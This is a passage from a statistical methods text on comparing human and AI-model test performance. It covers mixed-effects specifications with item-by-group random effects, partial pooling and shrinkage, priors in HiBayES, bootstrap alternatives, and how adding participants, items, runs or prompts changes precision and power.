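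Item-by-group effects can't reveal an advantage that applies to every item. If the AI model had memorised the whole test, the advantage would be included in β₁ and no single item would stand out.

A test may also measure different things in the two groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against evaluating AI with human tests, discusses the questionnaire item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In people, a general trait of open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variance in answers to this item. Language models' answers may not follow the same pattern, and open-mindedness may not be a meaningful trait for them. A low *r* is a warning of this problem, which can also occur when *r* is high.

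### The full specification

The two item effects replace the shared intercept. Participants' effects now apply only to human answers, and a new effect for prompts applies only to the AI model's answers:

logit of the chance of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ · group + human · [*u*_H(item) + *v*(participant)] + model · [*u*_M(item) + *w*(prompt)]

Here "human" is 1 for a human answer and 0 otherwise, and "model" is 1 for an answer by the AI model and 0 otherwise. The item effects *u*_H and *u*_M come from a joint normal distribution with standard deviations σ_H and σ_M and correlation *r*. The participant effects *v* and prompt effects *w* come from normal distributions of their own. In the notation of the lme4 package, the formula is:

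`correct ~ group + (0 + human + model | item) + (0 + human | participant) + (0 + model | prompt)`

The effects to the left of the bar vary between the units to its right. The 0 removes the intercept that lme4 adds by default.

- `correct ~ group` estimates the two fixed effects, β₀ and β₁.
- `(0 + human + model | item)` gives every item one effect for people and one for the AI model, and estimates σ_H, σ_M and *r*.
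- `(0 + human | participant)` gives every participant an effect. For the AI model's answers, "human" is 0 and the term disappears.
- `(0 + model | prompt)` gives every prompt wording an effect and disappears for human answers.

The AI model's answers still need an entry in the participant column, such as "none". By default, lme4 drops any row where this column is blank, which would remove all 10,000 model answers. Human answers need an entry in the prompt column for the same reason.

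If the analyst numbered the runs on each item from 1 to 100 and entered the run numbers as 100 more participants, with one ordinary participant intercept, `(1 | participant)`, the standard error of the group difference would be too small. The software would estimate a single variance from 50 people who differ in ability and 100 "participants" who don't, and the estimate would be roughly a third of the true human variance, or less. Runs in fresh contexts need no random effect because the mixed-effects model already includes the chance variation between them. If a session contains several answers, the analyst can add `(0 + model | session)`.

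The prompt term is useful only when the study has several prompts. The example has one, so the analyst should drop the term. β₁ then describes this AI model with this prompt. If a prompt might help on some items and hurt on others, the analyst can add `(0 + model | prompt:item)`, provided each prompt has several runs per item.

When people and the AI model answer different items, no software can estimate *r*, but the analyst can still give each group its own item variance. If difficulty varies more in one group, using one variance for both can make a real difference harder to detect.

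Many analysts write the item term as `(1 + group | item)`, which is the same model in a different form. With people coded as 0, the intercept is the human item effect and the slope is the item-by-group effect. In the example, the correlation between them would be about 0, because the earlier calculation assumed that item-by-group effects are unrelated to human difficulty. The version with `human + model` gives the correlation between the human and AI model item effects, which would be 0.57 for the same data. The correlation of 0 therefore doesn't mean that different items are hard for people and the AI model.

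Bates and colleagues also warn that simplifying a model by setting its correlations to zero has a different meaning depending on how the analyst coded the conditions. In the `human + model` form, removing the correlation assumes that human and model difficulty are unrelated, while in the `1 + group` form it assumes only that human difficulty is unrelated to the human-model gap.

### What happens without the item-by-group term

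Donnellan and colleagues simulated questionnaires to see what happens when an analyst ignores variation between items. In the simulated data, a characteristic of the participants had no effect on average, but it slightly raised the answers to some questions and slightly lowered the answers to others. The simulations covered 100 to 1,000 participants and 5 to 20 items, with 1,000 data sets for each of 72 settings. Averaging each participant's answers and running a regression on the averages gave too many false positives, but a model with random item slopes did not.

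The problem was worse with more participants and fewer items. With many participants, it was noticeable even when the item slopes made up only 0.549% of the relevant variance. Because the items are a limited sample, the effect on those particular items is rarely exactly zero. Adding participants makes the estimate of that effect more precise, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% as the number of participants grows.

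Random intercepts alone did not help. Donnellan and colleagues prove that, when everyone answers every item, a model with only random intercepts for participants and items gives the same estimate and standard error as averaging. A mixed-effects model reported as having "random effects for participants and items" may therefore give no more protection than a simple regression.

Being a person or an AI model is also a characteristic of the respondent, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose people and the AI model in the example were equally good on average at items of this kind, with the same variances as before. An analyst who left out the item-by-group effects would use a standard error of about 2.0 points instead of 2.9 and would find a significant difference about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 participants instead of 50, the rate would be about 64%. These findings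 would be errors only if the analyst were making a claim about items of this kind in general.

### Choosing random effects for repeated runs

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of random effects for repeated runs. Six language models read moral dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm one person to help others. They did this alone or after discussing the dilemmas with one or two copies of themselves. The regression compares the solo and discussion conditions and includes no human participants, but choosing its random effects is the same kind of problem as in a comparison of people and models.

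They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better.

| Random effects | Formula | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| An intercept for each dilemma | opinion ~ Group + (1 &#124; item) | 38,759.18 |
| An intercept for each dilemma and a slope for run number | opinion ~ Group + (Rep &#124; item) | 38,652.66 |
| Separate intercepts for each dilemma and each run number | opinion ~ Group + (1 &#124; item) + (1 &#124; Rep) | 38,761.18 |

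Giving each run number its own intercept raised the AIC by exactly 2, the penalty for one parameter that explains nothing. This is expected, since the third run on one dilemma has nothing in common with the third run on another. Keshmirian and colleagues chose the model with slopes for run number, which had the lowest AIC by more than 100. They describe all three models as nested, meaning that each is a special case of the next, but the second and third are alternatives, which the AIC can still compare.

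The slope for run number is harder to justify. It lets ratings of a dilemma rise or fall steadily from one run to the next, but fresh runs have no meaningful order. If the trend is real, something must have changed between runs.

None of the three models lets the effect of discussion vary between dilemmas, which would require the term `(Group | item)`. The study's results suggest it does vary. Discussion raised ratings by 0.594 on the logit scale for dilemmas involving direct harm but had no significant effect for those involving indirect harm. Keshmirian and colleagues report an overall effect of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.046. That standard error is probably too small for a claim about moral dilemmas in general. It is also too small for a claim about language models in general, because the regression pools six language models without a random effect for model, and their separate estimates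 range from 0.57 to 1.65.

Comparing AIC values could not have revealed this problem, because all three candidate models lacked the same term. The term belongs in the model because each dilemma appeared in both the solo and the discussion condition, so the effect of discussion could differ between dilemmas.

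## How partial pooling works and what it gives the smaller group

In the example, four of the ten people who answered item 62 got it right, as did 30 of the AI model's 100 runs. The raw percentage for people is 40%, but with only ten answers, the true percentage for people in general could easily be 55%. People average 70% over all items, and the items' true percentages have a standard deviation of only 15 points. An observed 40% is therefore more likely to come from a fairly hard item and some bad luck than from an item that people really get right 40% of the time or less.

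With no pooling, the analyst uses only the item's own ten answers and estimates 40%. Complete pooling ignores differences between items and gives 70%. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, which is 54% here. A mixed-effects model does this for every item and every participant. Statisticians call the movement from 40% to 54% shrinkage because it shrinks the estimate's distance from the overall mean.

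### The weight on a unit's own data

The weight follows from a short calculation. Let *w* be the weight on the item's own average, so that the overall mean gets 1 − *w*. The item's own average misses the truth because of noise, with a variance of noise/*n* for *n* answers. The overall mean misses it because items differ, with a variance equal to the variance between items. These two errors are unrelated, so the expected squared error of the weighted average is:

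*w*² × (noise variance / *n*) + (1 − *w*)² × between-unit variance

This is smallest when:

*w* = between-unit variance / (between-unit variance + noise variance / *n*)

In the example, the human item variance is 0.0225. The noise variance of one person's answer to an item is 0.1875, which is 0.1775 from single answers plus 0.0100 from differences between participants. Ten different people answered the item, so the noise variance of its observed mean is 0.1875/10 = 0.01875. The weight on that mean is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.01875) = 0.55. The item's observed mean is 0.40 and the overall human mean is 0.70, so the estimate is 0.70 + 0.55 × (0.40 − 0.70) = 0.54.

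| Estimate for people on item 62 | Result | Typical error for an item like this |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 40% | 13.7 points |
| Complete pooling | 70% | 15.0 points |
| Partial pooling over the human answers | 54% | 10.1 points |

These calculations are approximate because they use percentage points. A logistic regression does the pooling on the logit scale, where there is no formula this simple, but the answer for item 62 is almost the same.

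The weight rises with *n*, from 0.11 for an item with one human answer to 0.55 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred. The AI model has 100 runs per item, less noise (0.09) and more variation between items (0.07), so its weight is 0.99 and its estimate for item 62 moves only from 30% to 31%. Partial pooling therefore changes the estimates for the smaller group much more than those for the larger one.

### Stein, Efron and Morris

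In the 1950s, Charles Stein surprised statisticians by showing that pooling can improve on plain averages when someone estimates several averages at once and wants a low total squared error. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple shrinkage formula for three or more averages. Its expected total squared error is lower than that of the plain averages whatever the true values are, and the units don't have to be a random sample.

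Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, set out to show that the gain was large enough to matter in practice. They used 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. After transforming the averages so that each had about the same variance, they used a formula that put a weight of 0.21 on a player's own record and 0.79 on the average of all 18. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18 players.

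Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He had batted .400, the formula predicted .290 for the rest of the season, and he batted .346. Efron and Morris point out that the guarantee covers only the total error. For a single unit, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error by roughly a quarter of the number of units, or about 4.6 with 18 players. They suggest limiting how far any estimate can move, and one version of this limit predicts .351 for Clemente. People also already knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, and shrinkage makes most sense for units that nobody could have told apart beforehand.

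All 18 players had the same number of attempts, but the sample sizes in Efron and Morris's second example are unequal, which makes it closer to a human-model comparison. They estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood tests on 5,171 people. One city had 29% more positive tests than expected for the ages of its inhabitants, the highest figure, but with a standard error of 30 points. Its estimate shrank to 3.5%. Another city had 21% more than expected with a standard error of 4 points, and its estimate shrank only to 19%. Because the estimates shrank by different amounts, the cities' ranking changed, which can't happen when every unit has the same weight.

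Their formula for the unequal case is the one derived above, with each city's own noise variance. The method estimates the variance between cities from the data, so it needs several units. In our example, 100 items and 50 participants are enough to estimate how much items and participants vary.

### What the smaller group gains

Partial pooling helps most on items with the fewest human answers. In the sparse variant, an item with a single human answer has a raw score of 0% or 100%. If the overall human level is 70%, partial pooling turns these scores into 63% and 73%. An item with no human answer gets 70%. These estimates are sensible, but they mostly repeat the human average and contain little information about the item itself.

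Participants benefit in the same way. A participant in the main example answers 20 items, so the noise variance is (0.1775 + 0.0225)/20 = 0.0100. This equals the variance between participants, so the weight is one half. Someone who gets 18 of 20 right has a raw score of 90% but an estimated ability of 80%. This assumes she got a typical set of items. A fitted regression also corrects for how hard her items were.

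Shrunken estimates vary less than the true percentages, so counting them can give the wrong number of hard items. In the example, the standard deviation across items is 15 points for the true human percentages, about 20 for the raw percentages, which include noise, and only about 11 for the shrunken estimates. If the true percentages follow a normal distribution, about nine of the 100 are below 50%, but only about four of the shrunken estimates are. An analyst who wants to know how many items are hard should calculate the number from the estimated distribution of true percentages instead.

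### Using the AI model's answers to judge human difficulty

So far the estimate of 54% for item 62 uses only human answers. The AI model got the item right 30% of the time, 50 points below its average, which is also evidence that the item is hard for people. A regression with two correlated item effects uses that evidence automatically.

In the example, the AI model's item effect is the human item effect plus an unrelated deviation with a variance of 0.0475, which corresponds to the correlation of 0.57. The AI model's result is then a noisy measurement of human difficulty. Its error has a variance of 0.0475 plus 0.0009 for the noise in 100 runs. The best estimate weights each source by one over its variance:

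| Source | Distance from average | Variance of its error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of human item effects | 0 points | 0.0225 | 38% |
| Ten human answers | −30 points | 0.01875 | 45% |
| 100 runs of the AI model | −50 points | 0.0484 | 17% |

The weighted average is −22 points, so the human estimate falls from 54% to 48%, and the typical error falls from 10.1 to 9.2 points. The 100 runs improve the estimate about as much as four more human answers to this item would. Increasing the number of runs to a million would raise their weight only from 17.4% to 17.7%, because nearly all of the 0.0484 comes from real differences in which items are hard for people and for this AI model.

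As with the baseball players, the estimates improve on average, but some get worse. On item 37, people are right 55% of the time and the AI model 85%. If five of ten people get it right, the human answers alone give an estimate of 59%. The AI model's good result raises this to 62%, further from the true 55%, because the regression can't identify item 37 as one of the items on which people and the AI model differ.

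A shared item intercept distorts the human estimates much more, because the regression then treats the 100 runs as precise measurements of human difficulty and gives them nearly all the weight. On item 62, people scored 40% and the AI model 30%, but the estimated item effect of about −48 points puts people at about 22%, below either group's score. This happens because the regression subtracts nearly all of the AI model's 50-point shortfall from a human average that was already 10 points below the AI model's.

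This is a serious risk when samples are very unequal, because the reported results may look normal. In the main example, each item has the same number of human answers, so a shared intercept barely affects the overall human-model difference, even though the human estimates for individual items are badly wrong.

### The human average gains almost nothing

Partial pooling helps much less with estimating the average difference between people and models, which researchers usually care about more than single items. The item estimates shrink towards the overall human mean, which is itself estimated from the human answers. If the people sampled happen to answer better than people in general, all the item estimates will be too high.

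In the sparse variant, the AI model's answers can help only a little. Suppose the 50 human answers come from 50 different people and 50 different items. Each answer has a variance of 0.21, so the human average has a standard error of √(0.21/50) = 6.5 points. Now suppose the AI model has answered every item infinitely often, so the analyst knows exactly how hard each one is for it. She can check whether the 50 items were easier or harder for the model than the full set of 100 and correct the human average accordingly.

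But item difficulty makes up only 0.0225 of the 0.21 variance. With a correlation of 0.57, the AI model's results can account for about a third of that, or 0.0072. The remaining variance is 0.2028, and the standard error is √(0.2028/50) = 6.4 points. All 10,000 model answers therefore reduce the standard error about as much as two more human answers would. If people and the AI model agreed perfectly about which items are hard, the standard error would still be 6.1 points. This remaining error comes from differences between people and noise in their answers, which more model runs can't reduce.

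A regression with a shared intercept would make the human average less precise than if the analyst ignored the AI model's answers. She would be subtracting the AI model's full deviation on each item when she should subtract only about a third of it. This adds more variation than it removes and raises the actual standard error to about 6.9 points.

### Why not to pool people and the AI model towards each other

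An analyst could also pool one level higher, by treating "people" and "AI model" as two units drawn from a common distribution, just like items, and shrinking both averages towards a common mean. The lme4 term for this is `(1 | group)`. With unequal samples, this mostly replaces the human result with the AI model's.

Suppose 35 of the 50 human answers in the sparse variant are right, and the analyst fixes the standard deviation between groups at 0.1 on the logit scale. The difference between two groups then has a variance of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The human average has a variance of 1/(50 × 0.21) = 0.095 on the same scale. The shrinkage formula therefore gives the human data a weight of only about 0.17 and the AI model's level the rest. The human estimate moves from 70% to about 78% while the AI model stays at 80%, so the AI model's lead shrinks from 10 points to about 2.

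The standard error of the human estimate also falls, from 6.5 points to about 2.2, even though there are still only 50 human answers. The added precision comes entirely from the assumption that people and the AI model are nearly the same. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the human data get a weight of 0.95, and the estimate is about 70.5%.

The standard deviation between groups is harder to estimate from the data than the one between items, because there are only two groups and therefore only one difference between them, 0.54 on the logit scale. Assuming a standard deviation of 0.1 nearly eliminates the lead, while assuming 1 leaves it alone. Yet in the sparse variant, a difference of this size is only about 1.3 times as probable under the first assumption as under the second.

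Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, discusses this problem for Bayesian regression, where each unknown quantity has a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible its values are before seeing the data. If the prior treats every value of the standard deviation between groups as equally plausible and there are only one or two groups, the estimated standard deviation is effectively infinite and there is no shrinkage. Gelman finds this reasonable in a way, since it's hard to see how data from two groups could determine the right amount of shrinkage. It also fits Stein's result, which applies only to three or more averages.

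Adding groups helps, but slowly. Gelman reanalyses data on coaching for a school admissions test in eight schools, where the flat prior works well. With only the first three schools, the same prior gives substantial probability to unrealistically large standard deviations. For fewer than about five groups, he recommends a prior that rules out absurd values but is otherwise weak. He also shows that a supposedly neutral prior can determine the result. With all eight schools, the popular inverse-gamma prior pushed the estimated variation between schools towards zero and so increased the shrinkage.

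*Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) mentions another option, a prior that treats all amounts of shrinkage as equally plausible. This prior has good properties when there are many units, but with two groups it would still mostly determine the amount of shrinkage itself.

Shrinking the estimates for people and an AI model towards each other also assumes part of the answer, whatever the sample sizes. They are obviously different kinds of test-taker, and the study is meant to find out how different. Test items are more alike, and an analyst who hasn't seen any answers has no reason to expect item 62 to be harder than item 63. The AI model is more like Clemente, who didn't belong in the same pool as the other players because everyone knew he was exceptional.

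An analyst may still have good reason to doubt a large difference, for example if many earlier comparisons found small ones. It is then clearer to put a prior directly on the group difference β₁ and show the result with and without that prior. Otherwise the group should be a fixed effect, as in the full specification above. Each group then keeps its own average, and partial pooling applies only to the items and participants within it.

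### HiBayES and the claim about unequal samples

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for partial pooling in *HiBayES*, a well-known proposal for analysing AI tests. They describe a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and say the framework's conclusions are "far less sensitive to sample size imbalances" than those of conventional statistics.

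Their first example has one AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two kinds of task. It answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, each once. Luettgau and colleagues treat coding and reasoning as two draws from a common distribution and pool them partially, which is the same structure as pooling people with an AI model. Their priors, on the logit scale, are:

- a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the overall level
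- a half-normal distribution with scale 0.5 for an extra standard deviation in that level
- a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1 for the standard deviation between the two kinds of task

A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. With a scale of 0.1, it puts about 95% of its probability on standard deviations below 0.2. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors mildly informative.

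The estimated accuracy was 47% for coding, with a 95% interval from 44% to 49%, and 84% for reasoning, with an interval from 83% to 85%. A conventional *t*-test also found a clear difference (*t* = 27.30). Luettgau and colleagues object that the paired version of this test needs the same number of answers in both groups, so a researcher must either pad the smaller group or discard answers from the larger one. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary repeats this objection. But coding and reasoning questions don't form pairs, so the ordinary *t*-test for independent samples fits this design. That test accepts groups of different sizes, and Luettgau and colleagues use it in their next example.

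They also report that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, and conclude that the standard errors encourage overconfidence. But a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so its width is not comparable to a single standard error. For coding, the simple formula for independent answers gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from 44% to 50%. For reasoning, it gives an interval from 83% to 85%. The Bayesian intervals are practically the same, so partial pooling had almost no effect on them.

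That is unsurprising, because the smaller group has 1,257 answers. The two kinds of task differ by about 1.8 on the logit scale, far more than the prior makes plausible, but the smaller group had enough data to outweigh the prior. The example is therefore a poor test of whether the method works with a small group.

A better test is to keep the same accuracies and priors but assume only 50 coding answers. The estimate for coding would then rise from 47% to about 61%, only because the sample was smaller. With a wider prior for the variation between tasks, a half-normal of scale 1, the estimate would be about 49%. Other Bayesian statisticians use that wider prior, and *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, names it as the current favourite.

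The same choice matters when comparing people and AI models. For the sparse variant, with 35 of 50 human answers right, the half-normal prior gives a human estimate of about 78% with scale 0.1 and about 73% with scale 1. The 73% is higher than the 70.5% from a fixed standard deviation of 1 because the half-normal prior also allows much smaller standard deviations. Luettgau and colleagues defend priors because the analyst states them openly, so others can criticise them. That is an advantage, but readers can only use it if they know how much the result depends on the prior, so a comparison with 50 human answers should report the estimate under several priors.

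HiBayES does solve one problem that unequal samples cause. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives an overall accuracy of 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning because there are five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. The hierarchical regression puts the overall level midway between the two, so the larger sample doesn't dominate. Researchers could also average the two percentages with equal weights. The choice depends on what they want to estimate, and it rarely matters when comparing people with an AI model, since few researchers want an average over both.

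### Hierarchical regression and the bootstrap

The bootstrap is the main alternative for data with repeated answers. It draws new data sets from the observed one, with replacement, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the results. Drawing single answers ignores the correlation between answers from the same participant. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes two versions that account for it. A cluster bootstrap draws participants and keeps all their answers. A hierarchical bootstrap draws participants and then draws answers within each one, which gives more conservative intervals.

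In 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical Bayesian regression with the cluster bootstrap, a bootstrap over items and simple confidence intervals. It used question-and-answer benchmarks and a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The methods that did not account for the structure of the data gave biased estimates and could show false differences between AI models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical regression's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

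This is good evidence that an analysis should account for clusters, but weaker evidence that a Bayesian regression is better than a bootstrap that also accounts for them. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) tested several bootstraps on simulated results of AI agents that operate computer programs, where the true success rates were known. The 95% intervals contained the true value 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled only repeated runs of the same tasks, and 95% of the time when it resampled every level of the data.

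The bootstrap has trouble with very small samples. If all ten people get an item right, every new data set drawn from those answers is also 100% right, and the interval has no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* finds that bootstrap intervals are erratic when samples are small and the percentage is near 0% or 100%, and proposes adding an artificial participant to the data. Adding this participant is a mild form of shrinkage, so even the bootstrap needs some outside information when there are few answers.

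Shrinkage always makes estimates more stable, even when it pulls them towards the wrong value, so estimates that change little when data are scarce may still be inaccurate. With the standard deviation between people and the AI model fixed at 0.1, samples of 50 human answers with 60%, 70% and 80% right would give human estimates of about 77%, 78% and 80%. A cluster bootstrap would leave the estimates at 60%, 70% and 80% and give each a wide interval. If people's true level is 70%, the shrunken estimates would vary much less from sample to sample but would be consistently too high, by about 8 points.

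## Which extra data make the comparison more precise

A researcher with money left over could buy more model runs, recruit more participants or write more items. Model runs are by far the cheapest, but in a study like the example, adding more of them barely improves the precision of the comparison.

### The variance of the difference

If every item makes up the same proportion of both groups' answers, the item difficulty common to people and the AI model cancels out of the difference between the groups. The estimated difference is then the true difference plus four errors: the average participant effect, the average item-by-group effect, the human noise and the model noise.

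These errors are unrelated, so their variances add up. The variance of an average of independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws, which gives:

variance of the difference = participant variance / participants + item-by-group variance / items + human noise / human answers + model noise / runs

In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) derive a formula of the same form for experiments in which each participant is in one condition and both conditions use the same items. Those experiments have participants in both conditions, whereas this comparison has a single AI model on one side. The formula has no term for differences between AI models, so it applies only to claims about this model.

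The example uses round standard deviations of 10 percentage points for participants, 20 for item-by-group effects (instead of the 22 used so far), 42 for human noise and 30 for model noise.

| Source of error | Variance | Divided by | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.01 | 50 participants | 0.000200 | 25% |
| Item-by-group effects | 0.04 | 100 items | 0.000400 | 51% |
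| Human noise | 0.1764 | 1,000 human answers | 0.000176 | 22% |
| Model noise | 0.09 | 10,000 runs | 0.000009 | 1% |

The contributions add up to 0.000785, so the standard error is the square root of that, 2.80 points. A lead of 5 points is then 1.8 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. Treating all 11,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.50 points and put the same lead 3.3 standard errors from zero.

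### What each change achieves

| Change to the study | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.80 points |
| Ten times the runs | 2.79 points |
| Same participants, 40 items each instead of 20 | 2.64 points |
| Twice the participants | 2.44 points |
| Twice the items, same number of human answers | 2.41 points |
| Twice the participants and twice the items | 1.98 points |
| No new data, items treated as fixed | 1.96 points |

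(New items get 100 runs each, like the old ones. New participants answer 20 items each.)

Collecting ten times as many model runs can reduce only the 1% of the variance that comes from model noise. At the illustrative prices quoted earlier, $8 per participant and $0.002 per model answer, the extra 90,000 runs would cost $180. The same money would pay for 22 more participants and lower the standard error to 2.59 points. The first few runs are still useful, since going from one run per item to ten lowers the standard error from 4.1 points to 2.94.

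Doubling the items helps about as much as doubling the participants, and it needs no additional human answers because each item gets five instead of ten. Longer sessions help less than new participants because they reduce only the noise in the human answers, and tired participants may answer differently.

The standard error in the last row is smaller only because the claim is narrower.

As rules of thumb, Judd and colleagues suggest adding units of whichever kind varies more, or enlarging the smaller sample if both kinds vary about equally, since ten more units improve precision much more in a sample of 10 than in a sample of 300. In the example, the item-by-group effects vary more but there are fewer participants, so doubling either sample has nearly the same effect. Researchers can also reduce the variance by choosing very similar items, but their conclusions then apply only to items that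 similar.

### The power ceiling

Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference. If the true lead is 5 points, the example has only about 43% power at the usual 5% significance level.

More participants would raise this, but not to 100%. With 100 items, the standard error can't fall below √(0.04/100), or 2.0 points, however many people and runs there are. The power therefore can't exceed about 71%. With 25 items the limit is about 24%. Reaching 80% takes at least 126 items even with unlimited participants, and the requirements become realistic only with more items than that:

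| Items | Participants needed for 80% power, at 20 items each |
|---|---|
| 100 | Impossible |
| 200 | about 165 |
| 300 | about 103 |
| 400 | about 87 |

Judd and colleagues call this ceiling surprising because many researchers assume that a study with enough participants will have adequate power. They cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. The ceiling does not apply if the claim is only about the items on the test.

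The same calculation applies to studies of language models alone. *AMEL* (2026), which examines how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, has 8,387 bias scores on 63 items. Its power calculation uses the design effect for items to convert these scores to about 870 effective observations. Even an infinite number of scores on those 63 items would give only about 955.

That calculation corrects only for items, because their intraclass correlation of 0.066 is higher than the 0.026 for AI models. But how much each source of variation reduces precision depends on its variance divided by its number of units. Every AI model contributed at least 402 scores, so there were at most 20 models. When both sources are counted, the data are equivalent to at most about 400 independent observations for a claim about models in general.

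### Giving participants different items

Each participant can answer only a limited number of items, but different participants can answer different ones. If all 50 people in the example answered the same 20 items, the standard error would be about 4.9 points. Spreading the 1,000 answers over 100 items lowers it to 2.80, and spreading them over 1,000 items would lower it to about 2.0.

Judd and colleagues find that, for a fixed number of answers per participant, giving each participant different items always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. With 30 participants and 15 answers each, that would take 450 items instead of 15, which may be too many to write. Their compromise is to form three groups of ten people, each with its own 15 items, for 45 items in all.

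With only one human answer per item, the regression can't distinguish an item that is hard for people from one that a single person happened to get wrong, so it can't estimate how much items vary in difficulty for people. Collecting several answers per item avoids this problem.

Giving participants overlapping sets of items is usually better than giving them separate blocks. If ten people answer one block and ten others answer another, it is hard to tell from the human data whether low scores on a block come from weaker people or harder items. A simple way to create overlap is to shuffle the 100 items and deal them to five participants, 20 each, then reshuffle for the next five. After 50 participants, every item has exactly ten answers, and two people from different shuffles share four items on average.

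The assignment has to be random. If several universities each contribute their own students and questions, the universities become another kind of independent unit, and the study needs enough of them.

### Items that share a source

Adding items helps less if they are variations of existing items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many versions of each school mathematics problem. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten versions each. The templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so going from five to ten versions per template would have lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

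Those figures are for one model's score. The loss of precision is smaller in a human-model comparison, because a template's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both groups, but it can still be large. Suppose the example has only ten templates and half of the item-by-group variance lies between them. The item term becomes 0.02/10 + 0.02/100, and the standard error rises from 2.80 to 5.1 points.

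Qiu mainly asks whether researchers can predict such losses before running a study. Based on a pilot with 15 of the original mathematics questions, using ten templates was predicted to multiply the standard deviation by a median of 3.49, and the median measured on other questions was 3.52. The medians are over 20 ways of splitting the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the public results of ten earlier AI systems were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one, and the results of three were nearly as good. A human-model study can rarely be planned this way, since public results seldom include people.

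The predictions were accurate only when they allowed for the limited number of sources available. When a study uses a large share of a finite pool, less uncertainty remains, and the standard correction multiplies the variance between units by the share of the pool not used. Qiu found errors of 13–35% without this correction. In the example, if the 100 items were a random half of a defined pool of 200, the item term would halve and the standard error would be 2.42 points. If they were the entire pool, the item term would be zero, as in the fixed-items case.

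### People who judge many items

Human data have the same problem when a few people supply many answers. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in human ratings of AI output in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings and compared two simulated AI models, one that matched the raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly changed. They kept track of which person gave each rating in some analyses and resampled raters separately for every item in others.

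In tests by Pandita and colleagues, ignoring who the raters were made a study look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings from a set of 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people, the *p*-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored the raters and 0.045 when it kept track of them. On a set of social media comments rated in batches of 20, keeping track of the raters raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because the tests covered only a few numbers of ratings, with none between 1,000 and 2,500.

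They recommend more raters per item. This fits the variance formula, in which the participant term depends on the number of people, not on how many answers each gives. If 1,000 people in the example answered one item each, instead of 50 people answering 20 each, the standard error would fall from 2.80 to 2.44 points with the same total number of human answers.

### Prompts, judges and false precision

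So far the AI model has had a single prompt. Suppose its average accuracy varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. To generalize to prompts of this kind, the squared standard error needs another term, the prompt variance divided by the number of prompts. The standard error is then 3.44 points with one prompt and 2.87 with ten, even if the total number of runs stays at 10,000. Using ten prompts therefore improves precision much more than using ten times as many runs with one prompt, and it takes almost no extra work.

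If the analyst leaves this term out, collecting more data makes the interval less trustworthy. In the example, a 95% interval calculated without it would contain the true difference about 89% of the time. With ten times as many participants, items and runs but still one prompt, the interval would contain it only about 57% of the time, because the interval narrows around the result for that prompt while the error from using only one prompt does not shrink.

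Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge each of 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers using five prompts. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better answer. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs only 78% of them contained the target.

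His framework, total evaluation error, counts every stage of an evaluation as a possible source of error. It estimates variance components with a mixed-effects model and then projects the standard error for other designs, much like the table of changes above. The best change depends on the task:

- On AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge the responses, differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements between judges about particular items added 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts and eight repetitions, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.
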